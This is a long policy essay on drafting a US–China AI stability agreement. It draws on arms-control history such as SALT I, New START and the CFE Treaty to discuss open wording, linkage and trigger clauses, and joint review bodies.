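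A third technique is to agree on a general principle and let the people on the spot decide how to apply it. In 1972, after a series of dangerous encounters at sea, Washington and Moscow agreed that ships watching the other side's vessels would stay at "a distance which avoids the risk of collision". The Soviets had wanted fixed distances, but the US Navy refused. A safe distance depends on the ships, their speed and the weather, so an officer on the bridge could judge it better than the negotiators could. Serious incidents became less common afterward.

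The simplest technique is to use a term and not define it, which the SALT negotiators did with the word "heavy".

### The undefined word in SALT I

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Washington also wanted to stop Moscow from replacing small missiles with large ones, which can carry more warheads, so both sides promised not to convert launchers for "light" land-based missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones.

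The American delegation had proposed a definition of "heavy", but the Soviet delegation had refused to accept one. On the day of the signing, the Americans issued a unilateral statement regretting the refusal and declaring that they would treat as heavy any missile with a volume significantly greater than that of the Soviet SS-11, the largest light missile then in service on either side.

The negotiators did agree on a number for the silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Even this measurable limit left room for a much bigger missile. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so if its diameter grows by 15 per cent, its volume grows by a factor of 1.15², or about 32 per cent. If its depth also grows by 15 per cent, the factor is 1.15³, an increase of about 52 per cent.

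Soviet engineers had begun work on such a missile around 1970. From the mid-1970s Moscow put the SS-19 into converted SS-11 silos. The SS-19 was substantially larger than the SS-11 and carried up to six warheads that could hit separate targets, while the SS-11 carried at most three, all aimed at one target. American critics accused Moscow of cheating. The State Department nevertheless told Congress that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition.

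When the United States and the Soviet Union finally defined a heavy missile in the SALT II treaty of 1979, they set the line at the heaviest light missile then in service, the SS-19. They also limited growth in a silo's volume to 32 per cent. As defenders of open wording expect, practice had settled what the term meant, but in a way that suited the Soviet Union, which had built the SS-19.

If Washington had demanded a definition, it could have lost the freeze on launchers, and perhaps also the ABM Treaty. But leaving this term open was a mistake, because its looser reading allowed one side a new generation of missiles. The unilateral statement made this worse, since members of Congress who heard it in 1972 could easily believe that it bound Moscow.

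### "Human control" in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which has met regularly since.

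Human control held the talks together because almost every government could support it while deciding for itself how much control was enough. Campaigners asked for "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". By 2025 the chair was circulating a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. This formula combines the two preferences and lets each government argue about what the context requires. But CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different" from human control.

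Open wording also hid a disagreement about the purpose of the talks. A review conference in December 2021 agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). In 2023 governments told the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Governments for and against a treaty could both accept that mandate.

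The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination" of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had "functionally integrated combination". The chair told delegates that the new words conveyed the same meaning while avoiding terms they might understand differently.

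Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally integrated with the weapon, though it might still count as operating together with the weapon. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, and nobody could say in advance which parts made up the weapon. Sari still considers the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough because the governments had agreed on a set of elements for the first time.

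Negotiators also agreed to remove some wording from the UN text on AI weapons. American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of it on the last day, according to a Washington Post report summarised by China's state news agency in 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. They deleted requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that a human review AI-identified targets before a strike. The two delegations brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Human Rights Watch still judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

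Those negotiations have not begun. At the review conference in November, most governments backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes the final night in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. on 21 November both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026) reported the result among the existing treaty's 128 parties under the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

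For twelve years, the term "human control" has kept the United States, Russia and China in the same talks, but it hasn't produced a rule that any of them must follow. Governments already building autonomous weapons benefit from delay, so they have little reason to settle the term's meaning. Meanwhile, national rules can change while the term stays the same. According to the same Chinese summary, Trump ordered an update in June of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which contains provisions similar to some deleted in Geneva. If the new directive weakened them, American officials could keep endorsing human control while requiring less of their own commanders. The Trump–Xi understanding that humans should be "involved" in military decisions could be weakened in the same way.

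### When ambiguity turns destructive

Itay Fischhendler, a geographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied open wording in agreements over shared rivers in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008) and in related work on the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. Vague clauses in that treaty helped the two governments get it past opponents at home, but caused disputes once officials had to deliver the water.

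The treaty committed Israel and Jordan to cooperate in finding another 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water a year for Jordan. The negotiators didn't settle where it would come from or who would pay. Jordan's leaders could present the water as a gain, while Israel's could deny giving up any Israeli water. The drafters also set the quantity of river water each country would get, without saying how to divide a shortage.

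In 1999, after an exceptionally dry winter, Israel told Jordan that it would sharply cut water deliveries. Jordan insisted on the full quantity, and it took high-level political talks to settle the dispute. In a wet year there had been enough water to satisfy both readings, but in a drought any water one side kept was lost to the other. An AI agreement could come under similar strain if a serious accident occurred during a military crisis, when one side urgently needed information that the other badly wanted to withhold.

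Fischhendler's river cases are few and difficult. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of more than 140 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty register. Trained coders rated each one on a four-point scale from very vague to very precise (Koremenos 2009, *The Continent of International Law*). They rated a tax treaty between Italy and Australia very precise because it defines each kind of tax and the tests for residence. They rated the 1948 Genocide Convention very vague, and it is still an open question whether the convention obliges governments to prevent genocide by military force.

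Koremenos found that the vaguer an agreement was, the more likely governments were to delegate the settlement of disputes, for example to an arbitrator or a court. Governments that leave a term open therefore tend to appoint someone to interpret it. The link is specific to vague language, and it disappeared when Koremenos combined precision with other features, such as length and annexes, into a broader measure of how complete a treaty is.

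Governments can also deal with an uncertain future by limiting how long an agreement lasts, and those in the same sample were more likely to do so when they faced greater uncertainty. Koremenos's 2016 book, also called *The Continent of International Law*, treats imprecision as one form of flexibility alongside time limits, escape clauses and rights of withdrawal. A drafter who fears a change in relative capability could write a clear commitment for two years instead of a vague one for twenty.

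### Two readings of the May 2026 phrase

The "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 has no arbitrator and no expiry date, though Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, described it as guidance for "the next three years and beyond". The table compares the White House's fact sheet with Wang's explanation in the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

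| Question | White House | Wang Yi |
|---|---|---|
| What is stability based on? | fairness and reciprocity | three earlier US–China communiqués and respect for each other's "core interests" |
| What place does competition have? | not explained | "within proper limits", and it should not define the relationship |
| Where does Taiwan fit? | not mentioned | "the most important issue" between the two countries |
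| What was the main result? | new boards for trade and investment, presented as the cornerstone | the phrase itself |

Wang did not mention nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* concludes that the phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance.

Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, calls the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertises deals and Beijing advertises a doctrine. The history supports this. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, recall that China proposed "a new model of major-country relations" during the Obama administration and that Washington never fully embraced it. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, Xi also proposed the 2026 phrase. This time the Americans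 could accept it because they added their own qualifier and left out the Chinese explanation.

The two governments then set up the boards, held Xi's state visit and agreed on the AI dialogue and incident channel. The phrase should not get all the credit, since both governments wanted to preserve their trade truce and might have created the boards without it. The phrase probably did more for the AI dialogue, which needed a political justification that neither side would find humiliating. Sun and Zhang were already suggesting in May that the new framework could lead to official working groups on AI.

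The two readings conflict most directly over American arms sales to Taiwan. In the 1982 communiqué, one of the three that Wang cites, Washington said it intended to reduce these sales gradually and reach a final resolution "over a period of time", but gave no date. President Ronald Reagan wrote in an internal memorandum that any reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, a condition that Beijing never accepted. The sales have continued, and the Trump administration announced a package worth $11 billion in December 2025. By tying stability to the communiqués, Wang brought this disagreement into the new phrase.

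Sun and Zhang, who work at universities in Beijing, named further arms sales as a direct threat to stability. In Washington, Harding (2026) warned in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* that China could portray such sales as damage to the "political consensus" and use that to justify retaliation. Harding also treats the American qualifier as a condition, so that Washington supports the phrase only while it serves American interests. Each government can therefore wrongly believe that the other has accepted its conditions.

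In September China threatened to cancel the coming summit if the United States approved new arms sales first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The summit went ahead, and the two leaders repeated the phrase. A large sale approved soon after a summit would be a harder test, because Beijing would have to decide in public whether Washington had broken its word.

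For AI, the most likely test is a new restriction on chips. Wang's version includes respect for "each other's right to development", and CSIS believes Beijing wanted the phrase to help forestall new export controls. Chinese officials could cite it against the November 2026 American rule on renting computing power abroad. American officials could answer that their sentence does not mention development, and both sides would be quoting their own version accurately.

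### When open wording holds

These cases suggest three conditions for open wording to last: little is at stake in any single dispute, officials meet often enough to settle disputes while they are small, and neither side gains much more than the other from the looser reading. The table applies these conditions to the cases.

| Open term | Stakes of a single case | Contact | Who gains from the looser reading | Result |
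|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance between warships | usually low | yearly meetings of the two navies | neither, since both risk a collision | held |
| "Heavy" missile | very high | regular talks | the Soviet Union | failed within a few years |
| Extra water for Jordan | low in wet years, high in a drought | a joint water committee | Israel in a drought | crisis, then repair |
| Reduction of arms sales to Taiwan | limited for each sale | irregular | the United States, though both avoid a final confrontation | held for over forty years, with repeated disputes |
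| "Human control" of weapons | high | regular meetings | governments building autonomous weapons | talks continue without a rule |

Contact matters least of the three. American and Soviet officials talked throughout the 1970s and still could not stop the SS-19. The Taiwan case shows that stakes depend on how a dispute arises as well as on its subject. Few subjects matter more to Beijing, but each arms package is a limited event, and China can respond with protests or sanctions without settling the whole question.

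A change in relative capability mostly affects the third condition. Suppose an AI agreement bars "destabilising" cyber systems without defining the word. If neither country can build a system that would disable the other's nuclear command networks, a loose reading gains neither of them much. Once one of them can, the same reading could be worth as much to it as a new class of missile. Before leaving a term open, a drafter should therefore ask who would gain from the looser reading if the lead doubled or reversed. "Incident" could stay partly open for minor malfunctions, since both governments will see many of them and can learn from each one. The meaning of human control over a nuclear launch should not be left open, because the first dispute over it could end in nuclear war.

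Drafters should also mark the terms they leave open, which the 1990 text did not do. In SALT I, the American unilateral statement at least made the disagreement clear, but Washington then acted as if it had been partly settled. It would be safer for each side to write down its reading at signing and note which parts the other rejects.

Several signs can show that open wording is failing. A government may refuse to define a term while developing something close to what the definition might prohibit. A drafter may replace a contested word and assure everyone that the meaning is unchanged, as happened in Geneva in September 2026. National rules may loosen while the shared term stays the same. Official summaries may grow further apart, as when Beijing added "respect" to the stability phrase. The most serious sign is a government citing the agreed words mainly to accuse the other side of breaking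 them.

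## Tying the concept to other limits through linkage clauses

A linkage clause makes one commitment depend on another or on a stated condition. Drafters use it when events outside an agreement could defeat its purpose. Suppose two countries cap their long-range missiles, and one then builds enough interceptors to stop the missiles the other would have left after a first strike. If the cap depends on a limit on interceptors, the other country can then drop the cap. But linkage also means that a dispute over one subject can end cooperation on another.

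### Substantive links, triggers and political links

The table gives sample wording for each kind of link in an AI agreement.

| Kind of link | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Substantive link | "Each Party shall keep its training runs below the limit in Annex 1 for as long as the other Party keeps its missile interceptors below the limit in Annex 2." |
| Trigger | "If either Party deploys an AI system able to track the other's missile submarines, the Parties shall meet within 30 days, and either may suspend Article 4 until they agree." |
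| Political link | "The Parties will take further steps under this agreement as each shows respect for the other's core interests." |

A substantive link lets each side trade restraint in one field for restraint in another, and it lasts only while each side still wants what the other is giving up. Suppose country A has the better interceptors and country B is catching up in AI. B can press A to limit its interceptors by promising to limit its own AI training. If A's lead in AI doubles, A stops worrying about B's training runs and can build interceptors without losing anything it values. If B takes the lead, A badly wants B's restraint and has more reason to keep its interceptors few.

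A trigger helps the government that fears the stated change, usually the one behind. That government gets a right to talks, or to a release from its duties, without having to show that the other side broke a promise. If the lead doubles, the right becomes more valuable to the weaker side and more irritating to the leader. If the lead reverses, so do their attitudes to the right. Whoever decides whether the change has happened gains most, so a trigger needs a test that both sides can apply.

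A political link favours the government that can more easily do without the agreement. That government can keep finding conduct to object to, and the other can never prove that it has met the condition. Governments also impose such links without any clause, as China did in July 2024 when it suspended arms-control consultations with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The five-year deadline of 1972

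The ABM Treaty had no end date, while the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles lasted five years. The two governments linked them in two ways, one much more binding than the other. The Interim Agreement could take effect only when the governments exchanged ratifications of the ABM Treaty, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. That link worked because it needed only one act on one day. The governments also promised in the ABM Treaty to "continue active negotiations" on offensive arms, according to the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, but they set no deadline for finishing.

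Washington set the deadline unilaterally. On 9 May 1972 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Soviet delegation that the lack of a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years could jeopardise American supreme interests. That "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty", according to FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Smith added that the Soviet delegation also considered the talks incomplete without such an agreement, but Moscow had not accepted the deadline or withdrawal as the consequence of missing it.

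The five years ran out in 1977 without a new agreement. The two governments signed SALT II in 1979, but it never entered into force. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout. Its threat to leave had mattered in 1972, when Washington was still building missile defences, but was of little use after Washington closed its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976. Leaving would then have lifted a limit the United States had no wish to exceed and freed Moscow to expand its own defences.

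When the United States left the treaty in 2002, it relied on the general clause about supreme interests, not on Smith's statement, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. Treaties limiting offensive arms were in force by then, so the reason Smith had given no longer applied.

Moscow's matching threat also failed. In 1991 Moscow had declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty could be grounds for leaving START I. When the United States left, Russia renounced START II, which had never taken effect, but stayed in START I until it expired in 2009. START I gave Russia inspections and a ceiling on a much richer rival's forces, so carrying out the threat would have hurt Russia more than the United States. A country that has grown weaker may be the least able to act on a link it insisted on when it was strong.

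### What the New START preamble bound

Moscow wanted the 2010 treaty to tie cuts in offensive weapons to missile defence, but Washington refused to limit its defences. President Barack Obama agreed to wording that recognised the link at a meeting in London in April 2009, according to Russia in Global Affairs. The negotiators put that wording in the preamble. The table compares it with the other passages on missile defence, taken from "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) and from the two unilateral statements, which the Pentagon publishes together.

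| Passage | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Offensive and defensive arms are linked, and the link will matter more as arsenals shrink. "Current" defences do not undermine the other side's offensive forces. | disputed |
| Article V | Neither side may put interceptors in launchers for long-range missiles, or such missiles in interceptor launchers. | binding on both |
| Article XIV | Either side may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. | a right that each side exercises on its own judgement |
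| Russian statement | A build-up of American defences that threatened Russia's nuclear forces would be such an event. | a warning, with no duty for Washington |
| American statement | The United States will keep improving its defences, which are not meant to affect the balance with Russia. | a declaration of policy |

The word "current" suited both governments. Washington could cite the sentence as Russian acceptance of existing US defences, while Moscow could argue that it had accepted nothing that came later. The one binding limit barely constrained the United States, because the treaty exempted launchers already converted for interceptors and the US military had no plans to convert more.

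Each legislature then tried to establish its own interpretation. The *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) declares that neither the preamble nor the Russian statement creates a legal obligation and that better American defences would not justify a Russian withdrawal. It concedes that Washington cannot restrict Russia's right to leave. The Russian ratification law gives the preamble "indisputable significance" for understanding what the parties intended. It also lists as a ground for withdrawal a missile defence that could significantly reduce the effectiveness of Russia's nuclear forces. Kyl (2011), a Republican senator who had opposed ratification, called the disagreement "a ticking time bomb" in his speech *New START Treaty*.

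Russia did not withdraw from New START over US missile defence. In the decade after the treaty was signed in 2010, the United States increased its long-range interceptors from 30 to 44 and opened a missile-defence base in Romania. Russia protested but agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, because it valued the limits on warheads and launchers more than the chance to punish the United States over interceptors. It suspended its participation in 2023, mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

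By acknowledging a link without defining it, the two governments moved their main dispute into the next negotiation, which damaged the prospects for the treaty that should have followed. Russia wanted missile defence in that treaty, while the Senate had stated on record that further limits on American defences were against the national interest. The Senate had also told the president to seek talks on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and to keep missile defence out of them.

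The Senate also attached a link that Moscow had never discussed. If Congress gave less money than planned to a ten-year modernisation of American nuclear weapons, which Kyl put at $85 billion, the president had to report whether staying in the treaty still served the national interest. A future Senate or Chinese leadership could do the same to an AI agreement, for example by tying its support to funding for domestic chip factories.

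### Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal tank limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but it soon became outdated because the Warsaw Pact dissolved. In November 1999, the treaty's members signed an adapted version in Istanbul that replaced the two blocs' limits with limits for each country. Russia also made political commitments there to remove all its troops and weapons from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to finish talks by the end of 2000 on closing its bases in Georgia. It missed both dates, and NATO governments refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia complied.

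NATO members seemed to have strong leverage. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO with no limits on their weapons and couldn't join the adapted treaty until it took effect, so Moscow worried that NATO would stockpile arms near its border. The lower house of the Russian parliament approved the treaty by 355 votes to 28 in June 2004. But Moscow argued that ratification should not be linked to the withdrawals, according to Boese's *Dispute Over Russian Withdrawals From Georgia, Moldova Stall CFE Treaty*. Russia had removed 42 trainloads of arms and ammunition from Moldova in 2003, but only one had left in 2004 by the time Boese wrote. Moscow blamed separatists in the region where the weapons were.

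In 2006 Russia agreed with Georgia to withdraw its troops, so the pressure may have had some effect. The next year Russia demanded concessions from NATO, including the entry into force of the adapted treaty. In July 2007, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty. NATO had been working on a package that would move ratification and the troop withdrawals forward together, but presented it only after the announcement. The 2008 war between Russia and Georgia then ended serious discussion of the adapted treaty for some time. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, records that Russia cited NATO's failure to ratify the adapted treaty as one of its reasons for leaving the original in 2023. NATO then suspended the original treaty.

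The link originated partly in American domestic politics. Kühn (2009), in *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul*, traces it to members of Congress who distrusted Russia and President Bill Clinton's policy towards it. In 1995, Senator William Cohen proposed requiring the administration to report on Russian troops in Moldova and on compliance with the CFE Treaty in the same document. In Istanbul, Clinton instead made seeking the Senate's approval conditional on Russia reducing its forces near its southern and northern borders to the agreed levels. NATO did not make Georgia and Moldova its sole official reason for refusing to ratify until after a summit in Prague in 2002. Kühn believes this took arms control "hostage" to other quarrels.

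Kühn deliberately leaves aside Russia's conduct in those countries, and NATO had a better case than the word "hostage" suggests. The adapted treaty allowed foreign forces on a country's territory only with its explicit consent or a UN Security Council resolution, and Moldova wanted the Russian troops replaced by an international force. The connection was therefore real, but NATO chose a condition that Russia could blame others for not meeting. NATO also assumed that Moscow would keep wanting the treaty. As Russia recovered, it cared less about the reward for complying, while NATO lost its inspections of Russian forces. Officials could have seen trouble coming when the stated condition changed between 1999 and 2002, and again when one side denied that a link existed.

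### Reaching agreement and keeping it

Famous failures are a poor sample of linked agreements because the ones that work attract less attention. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) uses a better sample, drawn from negotiations over military alliances between 1860 and 1945. It includes talks that failed, since signed treaties alone can't show how often a tactic didn't work. It compares negotiations in which a government offered trade concessions with similar ones in which none did.

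Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, found that trade offers raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. If 40 out of 100 comparable negotiations would have succeeded without such an offer, about 76 would have succeeded with one. But Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found no positive effect for 1815 to 1859, when governments probably saw less value in trade offers. The sample for those years is small, but the contrast makes sense because an offer can't persuade a government that doesn't want what is offered.

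Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, examined whether linked agreements last by studying buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Their allies have strong reasons to abandon them, so they provide a hard test. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies, fewer invasions and fewer attacks by third parties than those in alliances without them.

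Some political scientists doubt that linkage itself helps governments reach agreement. James Morrow argues that the other side can read a linked offer as a sign of weakness. George Downs and colleagues suspect that governments add subjects mostly to agreements they were likely to reach anyway. Comparing similar negotiations reduces this second problem but cannot remove it, because historians can't observe everything that makes two governments ready to cooperate.

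The results also apply only partly to Washington and Beijing. The governments Poast studied wanted to be allies, and linking trade to their alliances gave each a benefit it would lose by breaking its word. The links of 1972, 1999 and 2010 instead made a treaty conditional on something else, which gave one side an approved reason to withhold or abandon the treaty if the condition was not met.

### Export controls and the AI talks

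The United States and China already link chip exports to minerals. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, describes a truce in which Washington eased some chip controls and Beijing suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. The US also sought to preserve an October 2025 pledge that neither government would take steps the other saw as a major escalation. One contributor, Paul Triolo, warned of a cycle in which "every control invites retaliation". A drafter has to decide whether an AI stability concept should become part of that bargain.

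In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safety measure for its own reasons rather than in return for a concession. Their model is the commitment on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima. Neither leader made it conditional on the other's conduct, so a new chip rule does not give either country a reason to abandon it. They also reject trading better chips for Chinese restrictions on open models.

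One practical argument against tying the concept to chip rules is that Washington rewrites them often, so the concept would need renegotiating each time. Chips may also be a weaker inducement than they look. According to contributors to DigiChina's forum, after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing held up purchases because officials feared becoming dependent on American technology. Poast's finding that trade offers helped only in some periods applies here too, since an offer of chips is worth little to a government determined to replace them.

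China's case for linking a stability concept to export controls starts with how US policy looks in Beijing. Xiao argues that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. Chinese officials can then suspect that "safety" is another way to hold China back. Chips are also the main input to AI models. If the concept limited training runs or the size of either side's lead, withholding chips from one side would directly affect the balance it was meant to preserve. Washington could hardly ask Beijing to accept a ceiling on its models while treating chip supply as a separate matter.

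Even so, Xiao proposes that the governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, not that Washington lift its existing controls first. This would be hard to do, as the United States showed in November 2026, when its rule on renting computing power abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the tests facing the two countries' détente.

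The Chinese argument is persuasive if the concept limits capabilities, as some Americans want. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes the talks will constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's, but he wants export controls kept off the agenda. Beijing could reasonably reply that the talks and the controls would then serve the same purpose. The argument is much weaker if the concept covers accident warnings. A Chinese commander who sees an American AI system probing a military network needs to know whether it has malfunctioned, regardless of which chips Chinese companies can buy.

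If the concept is built around accidents, the drafters could include the opposite of a linkage clause: "Neither Party shall suspend the incident channel because of a dispute over trade, technology or any other matter." If the American lead doubled, China would have more reason to use the channel as leverage to get chips, so the clause would matter more. If the lead reversed, Washington might want to use the channel to get Chinese technology. Neither government would welcome the restriction once it wanted that leverage, which is a good reason to agree on it beforehand.

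### Nuclear command, model security and military uses

The closest connection is between AI incidents and nuclear command systems, because a malfunction in those systems could look like the start of a first strike. But a clause that released one side from a limit when the other broke it would be a mistake. If China let an AI system start cyberattacks on American nuclear command networks without a human order, the United States would not become safer by doing the same. A commitment that protects both sides even when only one keeps it should be unconditional. The drafters could instead have a suspected breach trigger urgent talks, since discussing it would be more useful than copying it.

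Model security offers a better case for a substantive link. Methods for testing whether a model can attack power grids could help whoever stole them, so each government could agree to share such methods only while the other protected them to an agreed standard. But each side already suspects the other. Xiao describes a debate in Washington over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, meaning trained their own on the American models' answers, and a report in a Chinese government database of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. If any accusation could suspend the exchange, it would rarely operate, so the link should cover only confirmed theft of the shared material. Terms that also covered other thefts would benefit the leading country more, because it has more models worth stealing, and would benefit the other country more if the lead reversed.

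Military AI as a whole is too broad to link. It includes drones, logistics, intelligence and targeting, and neither government can see most of what the other uses. A condition that broad would resemble Russia's demand to take "all factors" into account, which no concession could satisfy. Arbatov also finds that nuclear negotiations have often been difficult when arsenals were asymmetric, and that rough equality has usually helped. Trading one country's drones against the other's satellites would add such an asymmetry to the text. A narrow subject that both countries can describe in the same terms, such as AI that locates missile submarines, would be easier to link.

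### A trigger clause with a number in it

New START contained a mild trigger that let either side raise the matter in a joint commission if it believed a new kind of strategic offensive weapon was emerging. The two sides still read the clause differently. The US Senate declared that future long-range non-nuclear weapons outside the treaty's definitions would not count as new kinds. Russia's ratification law held that the commission should settle whether the treaty covered a new weapon before anyone deployed it. Because the clause led only to a discussion, neither side could use its reading to stop carrying out the treaty.

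A trigger for AI could use a measured lead. Suppose the two countries agree on a capability index like Epoch AI's, and the best American model is 8 points, or about seven months, ahead when they sign. The clause might read:

> If the best model from one Party scores more than 15 points above the best model from the other in two consecutive quarterly reports, either Party may call a meeting, which shall take place within 30 days. If the Parties have not agreed on a response within 90 days of that meeting, either may suspend the exchange of safety-test results for up to six months. The incident channel shall remain open.

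At a pace of 14 points a year, a 15-point gap is a lead of about 13 months, so the lead can grow to that size before the clause requires anyone to act. The leader could avoid the trigger by keeping its best system for internal use. If its strongest model were 25 points ahead but it submitted only one that was 14 points ahead, the reported gap would stay below the threshold. It could also widen the gap on purpose, then invoke the clause to call a meeting, reject every proposal and suspend an exchange it no longer wanted.

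The trailing government could also abuse the clause by hiding a powerful model. If its real gap were 9 points, it could hold back a model worth 7 points and appear to be 16 points behind. After two quarterly reports, it would have a right to talks, where it could ask for chips. After another 90 days of disagreement, it could stop sharing its test results.

The number can also be misleading when nobody cheats, because the same gap in points represents a different lead in time if the pace of progress changes. If the pace doubled, a steady seven-month lead would set off the trigger, and if it halved, the leader could be more than two years ahead without setting it off.

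Two changes would make abuse less rewarding. Only the trailing government should be able to call the meeting, so that the leader can't use its own lead as an excuse. And the trigger should lead only to the meeting, as in New START, without a right to suspend anything. A government that hid a model would then gain little more than a meeting. However, the leader could attend and change nothing. A stronger penalty would be fair only if both governments submitted their unreleased models to joint testing, and neither has agreed to anything close to that.

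## Setting up joint review, amendment and exit

A trigger clause can bring two governments to a meeting, but the drafters still have to decide who attends, what those officials may change, what applies if they change nothing and on what terms a government may leave. Governments settled these questions differently in four agreements on subjects that kept changing: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, the ABM Treaty of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer.

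### Meeting on a date or after an event

If reviews happen on fixed dates, neither government has to explain why it wants to talk. In Article XIV of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Washington and Moscow agreed to review the text together every five years. But an important weapon or AI model may appear the month after a review. Reviews triggered by specific events allow a faster response, though one side has to declare that the event has happened, and the other may take this as an accusation.

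Drafters can provide for both scheduled meetings and meetings on request. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, called for a conference eight years after it took effect to consider new technology. Any of the five could also ask for an earlier one if changed circumstances affected its security. The ABM Treaty's joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year, and either side's commissioner could call an extra session, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976).

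An agreement can also restrict changes to set periods. Under a 1974 protocol to the ABM Treaty, each side could defend either its capital or one missile field. It could switch once, but only if it gave notice during a review year, the first of which began in October 1977. Each government knew years ahead when the other could make this change. Parties to an AI agreement could apply the same rule to changes in the tests they use to measure each other's models.

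### What a standing commission could settle

The commission did its best work on details. By July 1974 it had written procedures for dismantling surplus launchers and missile defences, and it later wrote rules for replacing equipment and switching defended sites. It also negotiated a protocol to speed up the urgent messages that the two governments had promised each other in a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. That protocol is a useful precedent for the US–China incident channel, which will need similar adjustments once officials have used it.

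Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described this work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He credited much of the commission's success to a rule that its proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them, though he admitted that this conflicted with the American preference for openness. The administration did inform congressional committees of specific understandings. If officials privately agree on what "incident" means in a stability concept, their successors and legislators may keep using a different meaning. The talks can stay private, but the two governments should publish every agreed interpretation in both languages.

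In November 1977 the commission also carried out the first five-year review. The parties concluded that the treaty was working and "requires no amendment at this time", according to the communiqué of the Standing Consultative Commission (1977). Fredsakademiet's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reports that whenever the United States raised a complaint about compliance, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the matter.

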